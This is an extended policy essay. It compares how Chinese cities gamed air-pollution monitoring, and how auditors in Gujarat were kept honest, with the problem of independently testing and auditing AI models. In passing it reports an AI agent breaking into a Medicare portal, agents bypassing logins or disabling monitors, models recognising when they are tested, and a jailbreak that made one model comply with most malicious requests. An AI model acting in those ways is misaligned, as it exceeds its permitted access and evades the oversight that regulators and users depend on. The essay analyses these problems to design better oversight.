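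The hidden pollution was enough to affect health. Greenstone and colleagues cite an estimate that a permanent increase of 35 micrograms in PM10 would shorten the average life in China by about 2.2 years.

### New monitors brought more fines and less haze

Accurate readings lead to cleaner air only if somebody acts on them. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, studied 177 smaller cities that received their first monitors in January 2015. They collected about 55,000 records of penalties from local environmental bureaus and matched many of them to factories.

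Before 2015, a factory's chance of a penalty for air pollution did not depend on its distance from the site of the future monitor. Afterwards, factories within 10 kilometres became much more likely to be penalised than those farther away in the same city. La Nauze and Tan (2024), in *A Comment on "Informed Enforcement"*, reproduced the result and found that it held up under further tests. The published estimate is an increase of 0.33 percentage points in the chance of a penalty, which averaged 0.46 percent. Penalties for water and solid-waste pollution did not change in the same way.

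According to the working version, Axbard and Deng (2020), the bureaus suspended production, ordered new equipment and imposed fines more often, but did not issue more warnings. They treated major polluters most strictly. They also responded to the readings. In dry years, when less rain washed particles out of the air, the increase in penalties near monitors was about twice as large as in wet years.

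To find out whether whole cities became cleaner, Axbard and Deng compared cities just above and just below a cutoff in built-up area that the central government used to allocate monitors. Cities just above the cutoff received about 1.5 more monitors than otherwise similar cities just below it. Each extra monitor increased the number of penalized firms by 13 to 27 percent, depending on the method, and reduced a satellite measure of haze by about 3 percent. The haze measure does not translate directly into PM2.5. Axbard and Deng estimate that each monitor lowered PM2.5 by 0.41 to 0.64 micrograms per cubic metre, or about 1 percent.

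The typical city in Axbard and Deng's study had about three monitors, so the total improvement would have been about 3 percent. An effect that small may explain why Yang and colleagues, who found that cities concentrated their efforts near monitors, could not detect a citywide improvement.

The monitors worked mainly by making it harder to fake compliance with an existing target. The improvement depended heavily on the mayor's chance of promotion. Mayors normally had to retire at 60 and serve at least three years in a post, so a mayor older than 57 at the time of the 2018 National People's Congress had little chance of promotion. In cities with such mayors, the effect of an extra monitor was 50 to 100 percent smaller. Extra monitors also led to few additional online searches about pollution, so public pressure probably did not cause the improvement.

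### Moving the bureaus out of the mayor's reach

With automatic stations, mayors still controlled the bureaus that enforced the rules. A reform that began in 2016 changed this by giving provinces control of the city monitoring centres and the appointment of city bureau chiefs, and giving cities control of the county bureaus. Hebei and Chongqing started that December, and the rest of the country had followed by 2020.

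Xu and colleagues, in their 2024 study of the reform, compared each city's official PM2.5 with satellite estimates from 2014 to 2020. They measured manipulation by

monthly change in official PM2.5 − monthly change in satellite PM2.5

After the reform, this figure fell by 1.8 percentage points, which the researchers interpret as a reduction in manipulation. The effect was weaker in cities with high economic growth targets, and they estimate that it would disappear at a target of about 10 percent a year.

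Their measure is hard to interpret. If a city exaggerates its progress, its official PM2.5 falls faster than the satellite figure, so the measure is negative. A further fall in the measure could therefore mean more exaggeration, not less. The measure would also miss a city that always reported 80 percent of its true pollution, because its official and satellite figures would change at the same rate.

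The evidence on enforcement is clearer. Xu and colleagues found that environmental penalties rose by about 17 percent after the reform, which fits the idea that bureaus became freer to act against local companies. But provinces have their own pollution targets, so the reform moved control to officials who also benefit from good figures. A provincial department may also find it harder than a city to monitor many distant bureaus.

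### From detention to prison

The government also made tampering riskier for the individuals involved. Under the revised Environmental Protection Law, which took effect in January 2015, police could detain company staff for up to 15 days for falsifying monitoring data to hide illegal pollution. Officials who altered data, or told others to, faced disciplinary penalties that could include dismissal.

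In January 2017, a joint interpretation by China's highest court and highest prosecutor's office made prison a clearer possibility by treating the alteration of an air-quality station's data, or serious distortion of its samples, as the crime of damaging a computer system. That crime carries up to five years in prison, or more in especially serious cases. The interpretation also covered anyone who ordered or suggested the tampering, so a bureau chief who only asked staff to "beautify" the data, as the one in Linfen did, could still be prosecuted.

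In March 2021, an amendment to the Criminal Law extended the crime of providing false certificates to staff of environmental monitoring agencies. A national monitoring regulation followed in January 2026. It aims to increase automation and make data more reliable, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on ecological environment monitoring* (2025). Climate Cooperation China's *China establishes a national environmental monitoring system* reports that the regulation covers both government monitoring and the monitoring companies must do themselves, and that it introduces new penalties.

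Prison sentences for tampering became longer, and automatic comparisons between stations made tampering more likely to be caught. Both changes came within a few years, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The Linfen case shows that neither was enough to stop everyone.

In its latest campaign against fraud, announced in September 2026, the ministry first asks monitoring agencies to inspect themselves and list their problems. Xinhua reports that the authorities will then make spot checks for concealed problems and "sham rectification".

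### How much of the cleaner air was real

Haze measured by satellite trended downward between 2011 and 2016 in the cities that Greenstone and colleagues studied, but reported PM10 rose in 2012 and 2013. The official figures therefore made the air seem to be getting worse when it was improving.

More accurate readings could also make a target much harder to meet. Cities had to reduce PM10 by at least 10 percent between 2012 and 2017. Suppose a city's true level in 2012 was 100, but it reported 78, the average error in the neural-network estimate. Its target would be

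78 × 0.9 = 70.2

Once its stations reported accurately, the city would have to actually cut pollution by about 30 percent, unless the government corrected the starting figure. A mayor who inherited that figure from a dishonest predecessor would have had a strong reason to put cotton in the samplers to lower the readings.

Official and satellite figures agreed more closely by the end of the decade. Xu and colleagues found that official PM2.5 readings fell much more than satellite estimates between 2014 and 2015, but that the two fell by similar amounts between 2018 and 2019. The early gap could have arisen without fraud, because each satellite figure covered a square roughly 55 kilometres across, including a lot of countryside, while the stations were in urban areas, where cities concentrated their efforts.

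Over a longer period, air quality improved far too much for fraud to explain. According to the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, which uses satellite-based estimates, China's average PM2.5 fell by about 41 percent between 2013 and 2022. The environment ministry reported a fall of about 57 percent in major cities over the same period. These figures cover different areas, so the difference between them does not measure misreporting. The satellite-based estimates are not completely independent, because scientists calibrate them partly with data from ground stations. But the American monitors also recorded a large fall.

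So the improvement in the air was large and real, even though officials gamed the targets. But Tsinghua University's *When the New National Standards Meet the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that spring and summer ozone rose by 15.4 percent under the 2016–2020 plan, while the other five monitored pollutants fell. The 2013 action plan had set targets for particles but not for ozone.

The evidence suggests that the targets caused part of the 41 percent improvement, but it doesn't establish how much. The best evidence for their effect is that monitors had much less effect where the mayor had little chance of promotion. Chen, Li and Lu found that cities also gave up some economic growth to meet their sulfur dioxide targets. But every province had air-quality targets after 2013, and researchers have no similar country without targets to compare with China. Public anger, new technology and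 changes in the economy would probably have reduced pollution somewhat anyway.

China plans to extend its monitoring further from 2026 to 2030. The plan includes a more integrated network of instruments in space, in the air, on the ground and at sea (Gong 2026, *Plan to Improve Eco-environmental Monitoring*).

### Taking AI tests out of the company's hands

The first step for AI would be for a government body to test the models itself, instead of accepting the company's score. This would stop companies from inventing results or choosing easy questions. China, Britain and the United States all do some of this, but none has a counterpart to the full network of automatic stations:

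| Measure | China | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests models directly | Yes, before a public chatbot's launch | Yes, by agreement with developers | Yes, often by agreement with developers |
| Unannounced tests with secret, changing questions | No known requirement | No known requirement | No known requirement |
| Companies must report incidents | Serious cybersecurity incidents | No known duty specific to AI | Some AI incidents, under California law |
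| Regulators automatically receive records of computing power used for training | None known | None known | None known |

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. China's cyberspace offices test mainly for unlawful content, using accounts that each company provides.

Regulators can test some models without the company's help. In September 2025, the American centre published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison. The centre is part of a government that competes with China over AI, but other researchers can repeat such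 tests because the models are public.

A regulator could also measure how much companies had been overstating their scores, much as Greenstone and colleagues did for cities. It would run its own test, with new questions of equal difficulty, on the version of the model that the company had just tested. Cities' air changes from day to day, but a regulator could keep a copy of the model unchanged between the two tests.

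### Secret questions and ordinary accounts

Direct testing does little good if companies can prepare for it. A regulator would have to change its questions often and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train a model on them. It would also have to send the questions through ordinary customer accounts so that companies couldn't apply stricter filters to the regulator's account.

The test would not need to be large. Consider again the chatbot that refused 98 percent of the dangerous requests in its company's question bank but only 71.4 percent of those in ordinary use. If a regulator drew 300 requests at random from ordinary use, the margin of error would be about

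1.96 × √(0.714 × 0.286 ÷ 300) = 5 percentage points

The regulator would very probably get a result between 66 and 77 percent, far below the company's 98. It could easily afford to repeat the test every month.

Keeping the test questions secret would not stop a model from recognizing on its own that it is being tested, and the British institute's results suggest that independent testers face this problem too.

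Direct tests may also change little if the results have no consequences. China can refuse to let a company launch a chatbot, but British and American government tests generally have no legal pass mark. A developer might still fix the problems the tests reveal, to protect its reputation or because its staff care about safety, but the evidence on ageing mayors suggests that a government should not count on this.

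### Automatic records of incidents and computing power

Incident reports still depend mostly on the company. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The rules would cover an AI agent that caused a major data leak, but not a dangerous ability that a company found in testing. A California law in effect since January 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. The law focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a breach like that of the Australian Medicare portal.

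An automatic system would send a record to the regulator whenever an agent did something on a fixed list, such as bypassing a login or disabling a monitor. Companies would find it harder to delay or omit reports, as long as the software recognized the event. OpenAI may have taken weeks to find the Medicare breach in its own records, so sending them to a regulator would have helped only if someone had searched them sooner. Companies could also switch off the logging, much as power plants used the bypass ducts around their scrubbers, so regulators would need to treat missing records as a warning sign.

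Records of computing use would help a regulator detect models that a company does not disclose. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and a data centre could report this without revealing what the model had learned. In 2023, President Biden ordered American companies to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. The companies would have supplied the figures themselves, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An automatic system would collect the records from the data centre, ideally one that the developer did not own. The regulator would then know that a large model probably existed, but would still need access to the model to test it.

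## Outside auditors and how they are won over

A regulator with access to an AI model still needs people who can test it, and it may have to hire them from outside. China's environment ministry similarly lacked the trained staff to run nearly 1,500 air pollution monitoring stations, so in 2016 it handed them to private firms that were neither regulators nor polluters. Some city governments then began buying other services from the firm that ran their stations. Reported pollution in those cities then fell, but satellite measurements showed no change in pollution.

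### Twelve lots, six firms

The ministry tried hard to keep the firms independent, as Fisman and colleagues describe. In October 2015 it divided China's cities into twelve lots and invited bids, and by December it had given two lots to each of six firms. A lot usually combined cities from distant provinces. One covered all of Xinjiang in the far west, along with some cities in Guangdong and Zhejiang near the coast. The ministry split most provinces between two lots and did not let any firm win both, probably so that it could compare neighbouring cities monitored by different firms.

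Cities had no say in which firm they got. The ministry scored the bids on experience, staffing, quality control and price, and it paid all the running costs. No firm ran stations in its home city. Fisman and colleagues also found no sign that firms tended to get cities that were nearby or that had bought from them before.

But the ministry still allowed the six firms to sell to local environmental bureaus, which buy their own monitoring equipment and services, generally for industrial zones and less urban areas. A city could therefore become a customer of the firm that monitored it, even though it could not pay that firm to run the national stations.

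### Cities became their monitors' customers

Fisman and colleagues collected 431 contracts that local bureaus signed with the six firms between 2015 and 2018. They compared what each city bought from its own monitor with what it bought from the other five, before and after the reform. A general rise in spending on monitoring would not affect this comparison, because it would benefit all six firms.

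In 2015, a city and a firm in the main sample had a 12.5 percent chance of signing a contract in any given quarter. After the reform, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for a city's own monitor than for other firms. The increase began as soon as the reform took effect, and there was no sign of it in the 2015 data.

That sample covers only the 128 pairs of cities and firms that signed at least one contract in those four years. Across all 1,926 possible pairs, the increase was 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 0.9 percent. Most cities never bought anything from their own monitor. In one comparison of 291 cities, only 34 did so after the reform, and those cities tended to be larger and more polluted than the rest.

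The age of a city's party secretary helps explain which cities did this. Fisman and colleagues used Axbard and Deng's cut-off for promotion, age 57 in March 2018, and left out Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, where party secretaries retire later. In the remaining cities, the increase was 21.8 points larger if the secretary was 57 or younger. Among older secretaries it was 3.5 points, which could easily be chance. The increase came mostly from secretaries who were approaching the cut-off.

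Including the four large cities shrinks the difference between younger and older secretaries to 13.8 points. Still, the pattern suggests that the contracts served leaders' careers. It also suggests that party secretaries cared about air-quality readings, even though Zheng and colleagues had found that only economic growth predicted their promotion.

### Lower readings, same air

The researchers then looked at what happened to pollution after a city first signed a contract with its own monitor:

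| Measure | Change after the contract |
|---|---|
| PM2.5 reported by the stations | Down 5.4% |
| PM10 reported by the stations | Down 4.1% |
| Air quality index reported by the stations | Down 3.2% |
| PM2.5 within 10 km of the stations, from satellite data | No change |

The reported figures dropped right after the contract and stayed lower in the following months. The satellite estimate has a margin of error of about 3 percent either way, so it does not rule out a small real improvement. But two other satellite-based measures, including one of haze within 5 kilometres of the stations, also showed no change.

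The stations sent their readings automatically, so the firms probably did not edit the numbers. Fisman and colleagues suspect that someone sprayed water near the instruments, and they tested this using the weather. Rain also washes particles out of the air, so spraying should make less difference in wet weather. In quarters with much more rain than usual, reported PM2.5 fell by only about 3.4 percent after a contract. This is consistent with spraying but does not show who did it, and a firm could have helped a city just by ignoring the city's water trucks.

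Officials who can get good readings without cleaner air have less reason to punish polluters, and penalties near monitoring stations became less common. Fisman and colleagues compared industrial companies within 15 kilometres of a station with companies 30 to 45 kilometres away. Before the contracts, a company had about a 2.9 percent chance of a penalty for air pollution in a given quarter. Afterwards, the chance rose by about 1.3 percentage points for the distant companies and fell by about 0.9 points for the nearby ones. Penalties for water, soil and noise pollution did not shift in this way.

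The companies near stations had almost twice the assets of the distant ones and emitted about 50% more nitrogen oxides, so enforcement moved from larger polluters to smaller ones. Axbard and Deng had found that when smaller cities received their first monitors, bureaus instead penalized companies near the stations more often. Some cities seem to have lost part of that benefit once they won over the firm running the monitors.

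### How much of the gain was lost?

To estimate the damage, Fisman and colleagues used satellite data on how much PM2.5 changed between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. Among the more polluted half of cities, the improvement was 0.56 micrograms per cubic metre smaller in those that had bought from their own monitor. The researchers compared this with Axbard and Deng's estimate of what automatic monitoring had achieved, which they give as 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms:

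0.56 ÷ 0.86 = 65 percent

0.56 ÷ 0.42 = 133 percent

They conclude that collusion undid roughly 65 to 130 percent of the reform's gain in these cities. A figure above 100 percent would mean the air ended up worse than without the reform.

The researchers call this estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms came from an earlier reform that installed automatic stations, not from the transfer of those stations to private firms. In the cleaner half of cities, the contracts made no clear difference to actual pollution.

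The effect on national figures was also small. Cities that bought from their own monitors accounted for about 13 percent of the station readings. If all of those readings were 5.4 percent too low, the national average would be too low by only

0.13 × 5.4 = 0.7 percent

After 2016, the monthly peaks that stations reported kept falling while the satellite figures stayed flat. The contracts can explain only a small part of that difference. Firms may also have been lenient with other cities in the hope of winning business there, which this calculation would miss.

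### Could the contracts be innocent?

Fisman and colleagues infer from the timing that cities and firms had an unspoken bargain to exchange contracts for lower readings. They consider several other explanations, and no document or witness shows that such a bargain existed.

Officials may buy from the firm that runs their city's stations because they have come to know and trust it, and the researchers cannot rule this out. But the contracts increased suddenly, and trust usually grows slowly. The increase was also no larger for firms based far away, which would have gained the most from an introduction. Nor would familiarity explain why the readings fell, unless it also made collusion easier.

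Cities might have wanted equipment that matched the national stations. The researchers found one firm's equipment list, and none of the brands on it belonged to the six firms.

Pollution readings did not rise before the contracts, as they should have if the bargain had run the other way, with firms keeping readings high until a city paid them. A city could also have reported such a firm to the ministry. The researchers also compared these cities with others that signed contracts at the same time with one of the six firms, but not with the firm that monitored them. Relative to that group, reported PM2.5 in the cities that hired their own monitoring firm fell by about 8 percent, a larger drop than in the main result.

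The study covers only the first round of contracts, from 2016 to 2018. The ministry may have supervised the firms better in later rounds.

### An experiment with honest auditing in Gujarat

In China, the firms did not stay independent because they could still do business with the cities they monitored. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested a more complete set of safeguards.

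Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The system already had rules against cheating. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

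These rules did not work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

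Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
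- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The average fee in the second year was still 45,000 rupees, so paying for accuracy cost nothing extra.

To find out how honest the ordinary auditors were, the researchers also had the colleges recheck a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93 percent of plants as meeting the limit on particles from their boilers, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, much like PM10 readings in Chinese cities before automation:

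| Share of particle readings between 75 and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining cluster in the table shows.

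Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, where their incentives were different. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore cannot explain the whole improvement.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to those of plants under the old system, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

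The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody rechecks the readings, a plant can bribe even a randomly assigned auditor. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even with rechecks. And if the fee does not cover the cost of the measurements, an auditor may skip them no matter who made the assignment.

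### What China's reform lacked

China's reform had two of Gujarat's safeguards, in that cities neither chose their monitors nor paid them. Tenders did not assign the monitoring firms at random, but they did stop cities from choosing lenient ones.

The rechecks were weaker. The ministry could catch cotton in one sampler by comparing neighbouring stations, but it would find a 5 percent fall at all of a city's stations much harder to notice. The closest equivalent to Gujarat's method would be for a separate team to arrive unannounced with its own instruments and measure the air beside the station. Fisman and colleagues do not mention any bonus for accuracy in the firms' contracts either.

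The reform also still let the firms sell other services to the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues suggest the ministry could have restricted this, but they warn fewer firms might then have bid. The ministry could have made up for this by paying more for the monitoring. In Gujarat, auditors were keen to join the new system, partly because it paid almost twice the usual fee.

### The 2026 drive against monitoring fraud

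Many Chinese factories hire private agencies to measure their pollution, much as plants in Gujarat hired their auditors. Xinhua reported in August 2026 that regulators in Anhui province had caught some of these agencies issuing false reports for profit.

The environment minister's 18 September warning about such fraud opened a national campaign, which has three stages, according to Xinhua. First the agencies inspect themselves. Then the authorities make them correct any problems and punish violations. Finally, the ministry tightens routine supervision, with new rules and an online platform for managing the agencies.

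At the same time, the ministry issued a notice jointly with China's highest court, its highest prosecutor's office, the police ministry and the market regulator. Xinhua's *五部门印发通知严惩生态环境技术服务机构弄虚作假* (2026), published on 21 September, summarizes its 11 measures. They include using AI to spot abnormal data, rewarding people who report fraud, and sharing evidence between regulators and the police. Inspectors will also return to agencies punished in recent years to check that they have not started cheating again.

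By late November, the self-inspections were over and local authorities were making spot checks. In China News Service's *五部门联合打击生态环境监测机构弄虚作假* (2026), Zhao Shixin, the head of the ministry's enforcement bureau, lists three warning signs that will bring closer inspection:

- unusually low contract prices
- an unusually large share of work outside the agency's home area
- more work than the agency has the capacity to do

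The first of these would have identified many of the auditors in Gujarat. Zhao also said the authorities would punish factories that ordered, joined in or tolerated fraud. Regulators plan to share lists of banned staff so that the same people cannot return under another company's name.

These measures make fraud riskier, which should reduce it under the simple model of misreporting. But none of the 11 measures, as Xinhua summarizes them, changes who chooses or pays the agency. A factory can still take its business to an agency that gives it good results. The campaign's effect might also be temporary, like that of the central inspections of power plants, unless the new rules bring regular rechecks.

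Zhao did not mention the firms that run the national air stations. The campaign targets forged reports, and it is unclear whether it would catch a firm that produces genuine readings but ignores a water truck outside the station.

### Six AI companies choose their auditors

The American AI companies that promised to form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026 also agreed to hire outside auditors by then. Under the accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behavior. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems.

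Adding an outside auditor is better than relying on an internal team alone, because the auditor does not depend on the company for its whole income. A board committee may also be more willing than the executives to hear bad news. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies in the accord have not set a date for the auditors to finish their work. An auditor may also start before the minimum standards for safety controls are in place, and then have to judge a company by standards that the company wrote.

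President Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the companies are "going to be policing each other". Rivals have a reason to expose a bad audit, but they cannot see each other's unreleased models, and all six companies might prefer to avoid a scandal that could lead to stricter rules.

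Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the evidence from China and Gujarat shows that the question is good.

### Who selects, who pays and who rechecks

Auditors in other fields work under stricter rules. After accounting scandals, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Duflo and colleagues note that it limits the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. It also created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, and that investigates and fines auditors. Three former heads of the American financial regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but this did not become law.

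Some laws already require audits of software. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor cannot have sold the platform other services on the same subject in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from someone with no financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker. California's law on advanced AI models requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any.

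| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Limits on other business | Who rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | None that the study mentions | The regulator, in theory |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | None that the study mentions | Engineering colleges, 20% of readings |
| China's national air stations from 2016 | The environment ministry | The environment ministry | None on sales to the same city | Software and ministry inspectors |
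| American public companies' accounts | The company | The company | Yes, by law | An oversight body |
| Large online platforms in the EU | The platform | The platform | Yes, for 12 months before and after | The European Commission can investigate |
| Chinese chatbots, if the company hires an assessor | The company | The company | None known | Two levels of government test the model |
| Six American AI companies | The company | Presumably the company | None announced | Nobody yet |

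On these four points, the American AI accord most resembles Gujarat's old system. Its auditors won't necessarily lie, because those with good reputations could lose them, and the public is watching these companies much more closely than it watched textile plants in Gujarat. But an auditor that wants the contract again next year has a reason to describe a serious weakness as a minor one.

China's experience suggests that other business with an AI developer could influence an auditor as much as the audit fee. An accounting or consulting firm could audit a developer while reselling its models or advising clients on how to use them. A smaller evaluator might depend on the developer for free computing time or early access to new models. Even if the government chose the auditor and paid for the audit, the developer could still offer these benefits, just as Chinese cities could offer equipment contracts.

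China's AI assessors could face pressure from companies and cities to be lenient. The company pays for the assessment, and a city that wants the company to succeed could buy other services from the assessor. Official tests before launch should catch some lenient assessments, but not those of later updates.

### Applying Gujarat's method to AI

A government could adapt the Gujarat system fairly directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign the auditors and pay them a fixed fee from it. During the audit and for some time afterwards, auditors could not sell anything else to the developers they audited or accept free services from them. A second team would repeat some of the tests, and the most accurate auditors would earn more.

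The rechecks would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. Suppose an auditor files ten false reports and each has a 20 percent chance of a recheck. The chance of escaping every one is

0.8¹⁰ = 11 percent

An AI auditor might write only two reports a year. If both were false, the chance of escaping would be

0.8² = 64 percent

With only a handful of leading developers, a government could recheck at least part of every audit. The second team would need the same version of the model and the same access as the first, or an honest difference in their results could look like fraud.

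Random assignment would also be harder, because few organizations can test the most advanced models and each would meet the same developers repeatedly. Developers might object that a randomly chosen auditor could leak their secrets. To address this, the public body could approve a small group of auditors in advance and make them liable for leaks.

Auditors would also need the right to publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment show. A developer may have good reasons to hide technical details from competitors, but it should not decide what the regulator sees. Under Gujarat's rules, the auditor's report went to the regulator as well as to the plant.

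## How AI safety differs from air quality as a thing to measure and enforce

Rechecks can keep an auditor honest, but local officials could still help an AI company hide problems from whoever inspects it. *Local detours on a narrow path*, the 2025 forum essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China, argues this by direct comparison with smog:

- Beijing makes the rules but leaves much of the daily enforcement to local governments.
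- Local leaders gain from growth, investment and prestige.
- A leading AI laboratory can bring a city all of these.
- Officials will therefore protect the laboratory, as officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement.

The claim about local leaders' motives has good support. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which describes what they learned at an AI conference in Shanghai that July, lists four things that count in assessments of regional leaders: jobs, growth in businesses and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. The list omits AI safety, but it can't be complete, because it also omits pollution, which certainly counts. Local governments are also trying to buy shares in AI startups, which would give them a direct financial reason to protect those companies.

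The claim about enforcement is weaker, because a public chatbot needs the CAC's approval, and a mayor who wants to protect a local company can't grant it. Local protection would matter more for things that Beijing rarely checks, such as updates after launch.

The comparison also leaves out that officials falsified pollution readings partly because their own scores depended on the readings. Officials have no known AI safety score, so a mayor who shielded a laboratory today would be protecting a local employer. A score would also give the mayor a personal reason to shield it.

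Reported PM10 became much more accurate when monitoring stations were automated, mostly before Beijing's inspections began, and sulfur dioxide around power plants rose again after the inspectors left. This doesn't fit well with the essay's claim that local protection of polluters eased only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. If automated monitoring did more than inspections, enforcing AI safety targets depends heavily on whether anyone can build similar instruments for AI.

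### Nuclear power as a counterexample

The essay also cites China's civil nuclear regulation, which is by most accounts a success even though the regulators belong to Party-led ministries and are not independent. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit Chinese sites under a treaty and work with two central bodies, the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. The author concludes that competence, transparency and oversight are realistic goals for AI regulation in China even if independence is not.

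The IAEA's inspectors check only that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, and China, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civil sites to open to them. Preventing accidents is mainly the job of Chinese regulators. Still, Beijing will accept foreign inspectors at some sensitive sites. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai suggested, without prompting, an IAEA-style international standard for testing AI.

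Nuclear regulators have two big advantages. A few state-owned companies run China's reactors, so the central government can supervise each one. Inspectors can also weigh the dangerous material, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

AI also has few leading developers, but nobody can measure how dangerous a model is. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says that AI has "no common measuring stick", whereas nuclear facilities have hazard categories with safeguards for each. It calls on federal agencies to publish similar hazard levels for AI within six months.

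### No agreed unit

PM2.5 is measured in micrograms per cubic metre, and two good instruments side by side should give nearly the same reading. Catastrophic AI risk has no such unit. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority.

The available substitutes rely heavily on judgement. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives AI companies letter grades, and none got above a C- for existential safety, which concerns risks to humanity's survival. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven reviewers graded 37 indicators using mostly public documents, plus a survey that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer. A company could therefore improve its grade by publishing more, without making its models safer.

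A regulator that wanted a single score would also have to decide how to combine different risks. Suppose it gives two models these invented danger scores out of 100:

| | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Simple average | Average if loss of control counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Model B | 40 | 50 | 45 | 47 |

Model A is more dangerous by the simple average, but Model B is more dangerous if loss of control counts double. An official who wanted to help the maker of Model A could change how much each risk counts without altering any test results.

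China's old air pollution index avoided this by reporting only the worst of three pollutants. A regulator could do the same with AI, but would first need to know whether an 80 for cyberattacks is worse than a 50 for loss of control. Without a common unit, a company or official can make a score look better just by arguing over definitions, and a researcher will find it much harder to prove the score wrong.

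### Residents can see smog

Residents of Chinese cities could compare official claims about smog with what they saw outside, but a model's ability to help someone make a weapon may stay hidden until somebody uses it.

Even a long period without a disaster says little about the danger. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that none happens in five years is

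0.99⁵⁰ = 61 percent

If each developer's annual chance of a catastrophe were only 0.01 percent, the chance of five years without one would be 99.5 percent. A government that had seen no catastrophe could easily be facing either that risk or one a hundred times as high. By contrast, a single hour's reading is enough to tell clean air from heavy smog.

Smaller incidents give some warning, but they can be hard to spot. Hu Naying, an official at the state think tank CAICT, wrote in an October 2026 commentary for Xinhua that an AI agent's abnormal actions may be hidden among many normal ones, and that its final answer may not reveal them.

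Residents are also less likely to demand action on risks they can't see. When central inspectors asked for complaints about pollution, people reported barbecue smoke more readily than sulfur dioxide. In AI, fake videos and offensive answers are similarly easy to notice, and China's tests and campaigns concentrate on this kind of content.

The harm may also fall far from the people responsible. When an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal, the victims were in Australia. Sulfur dioxide crosses borders too, but at least some of a city's pollution harms its own residents, who can complain to the mayor.

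### Few developers but many copies

A city can have thousands of polluters, and Beijing needs local bureaus to watch them. There are far fewer leading AI developers, and their number is shrinking in China. Graylin and colleagues report that the exhibition at the Shanghai conference featured more than 100 models in 2025 and many fewer in 2026.

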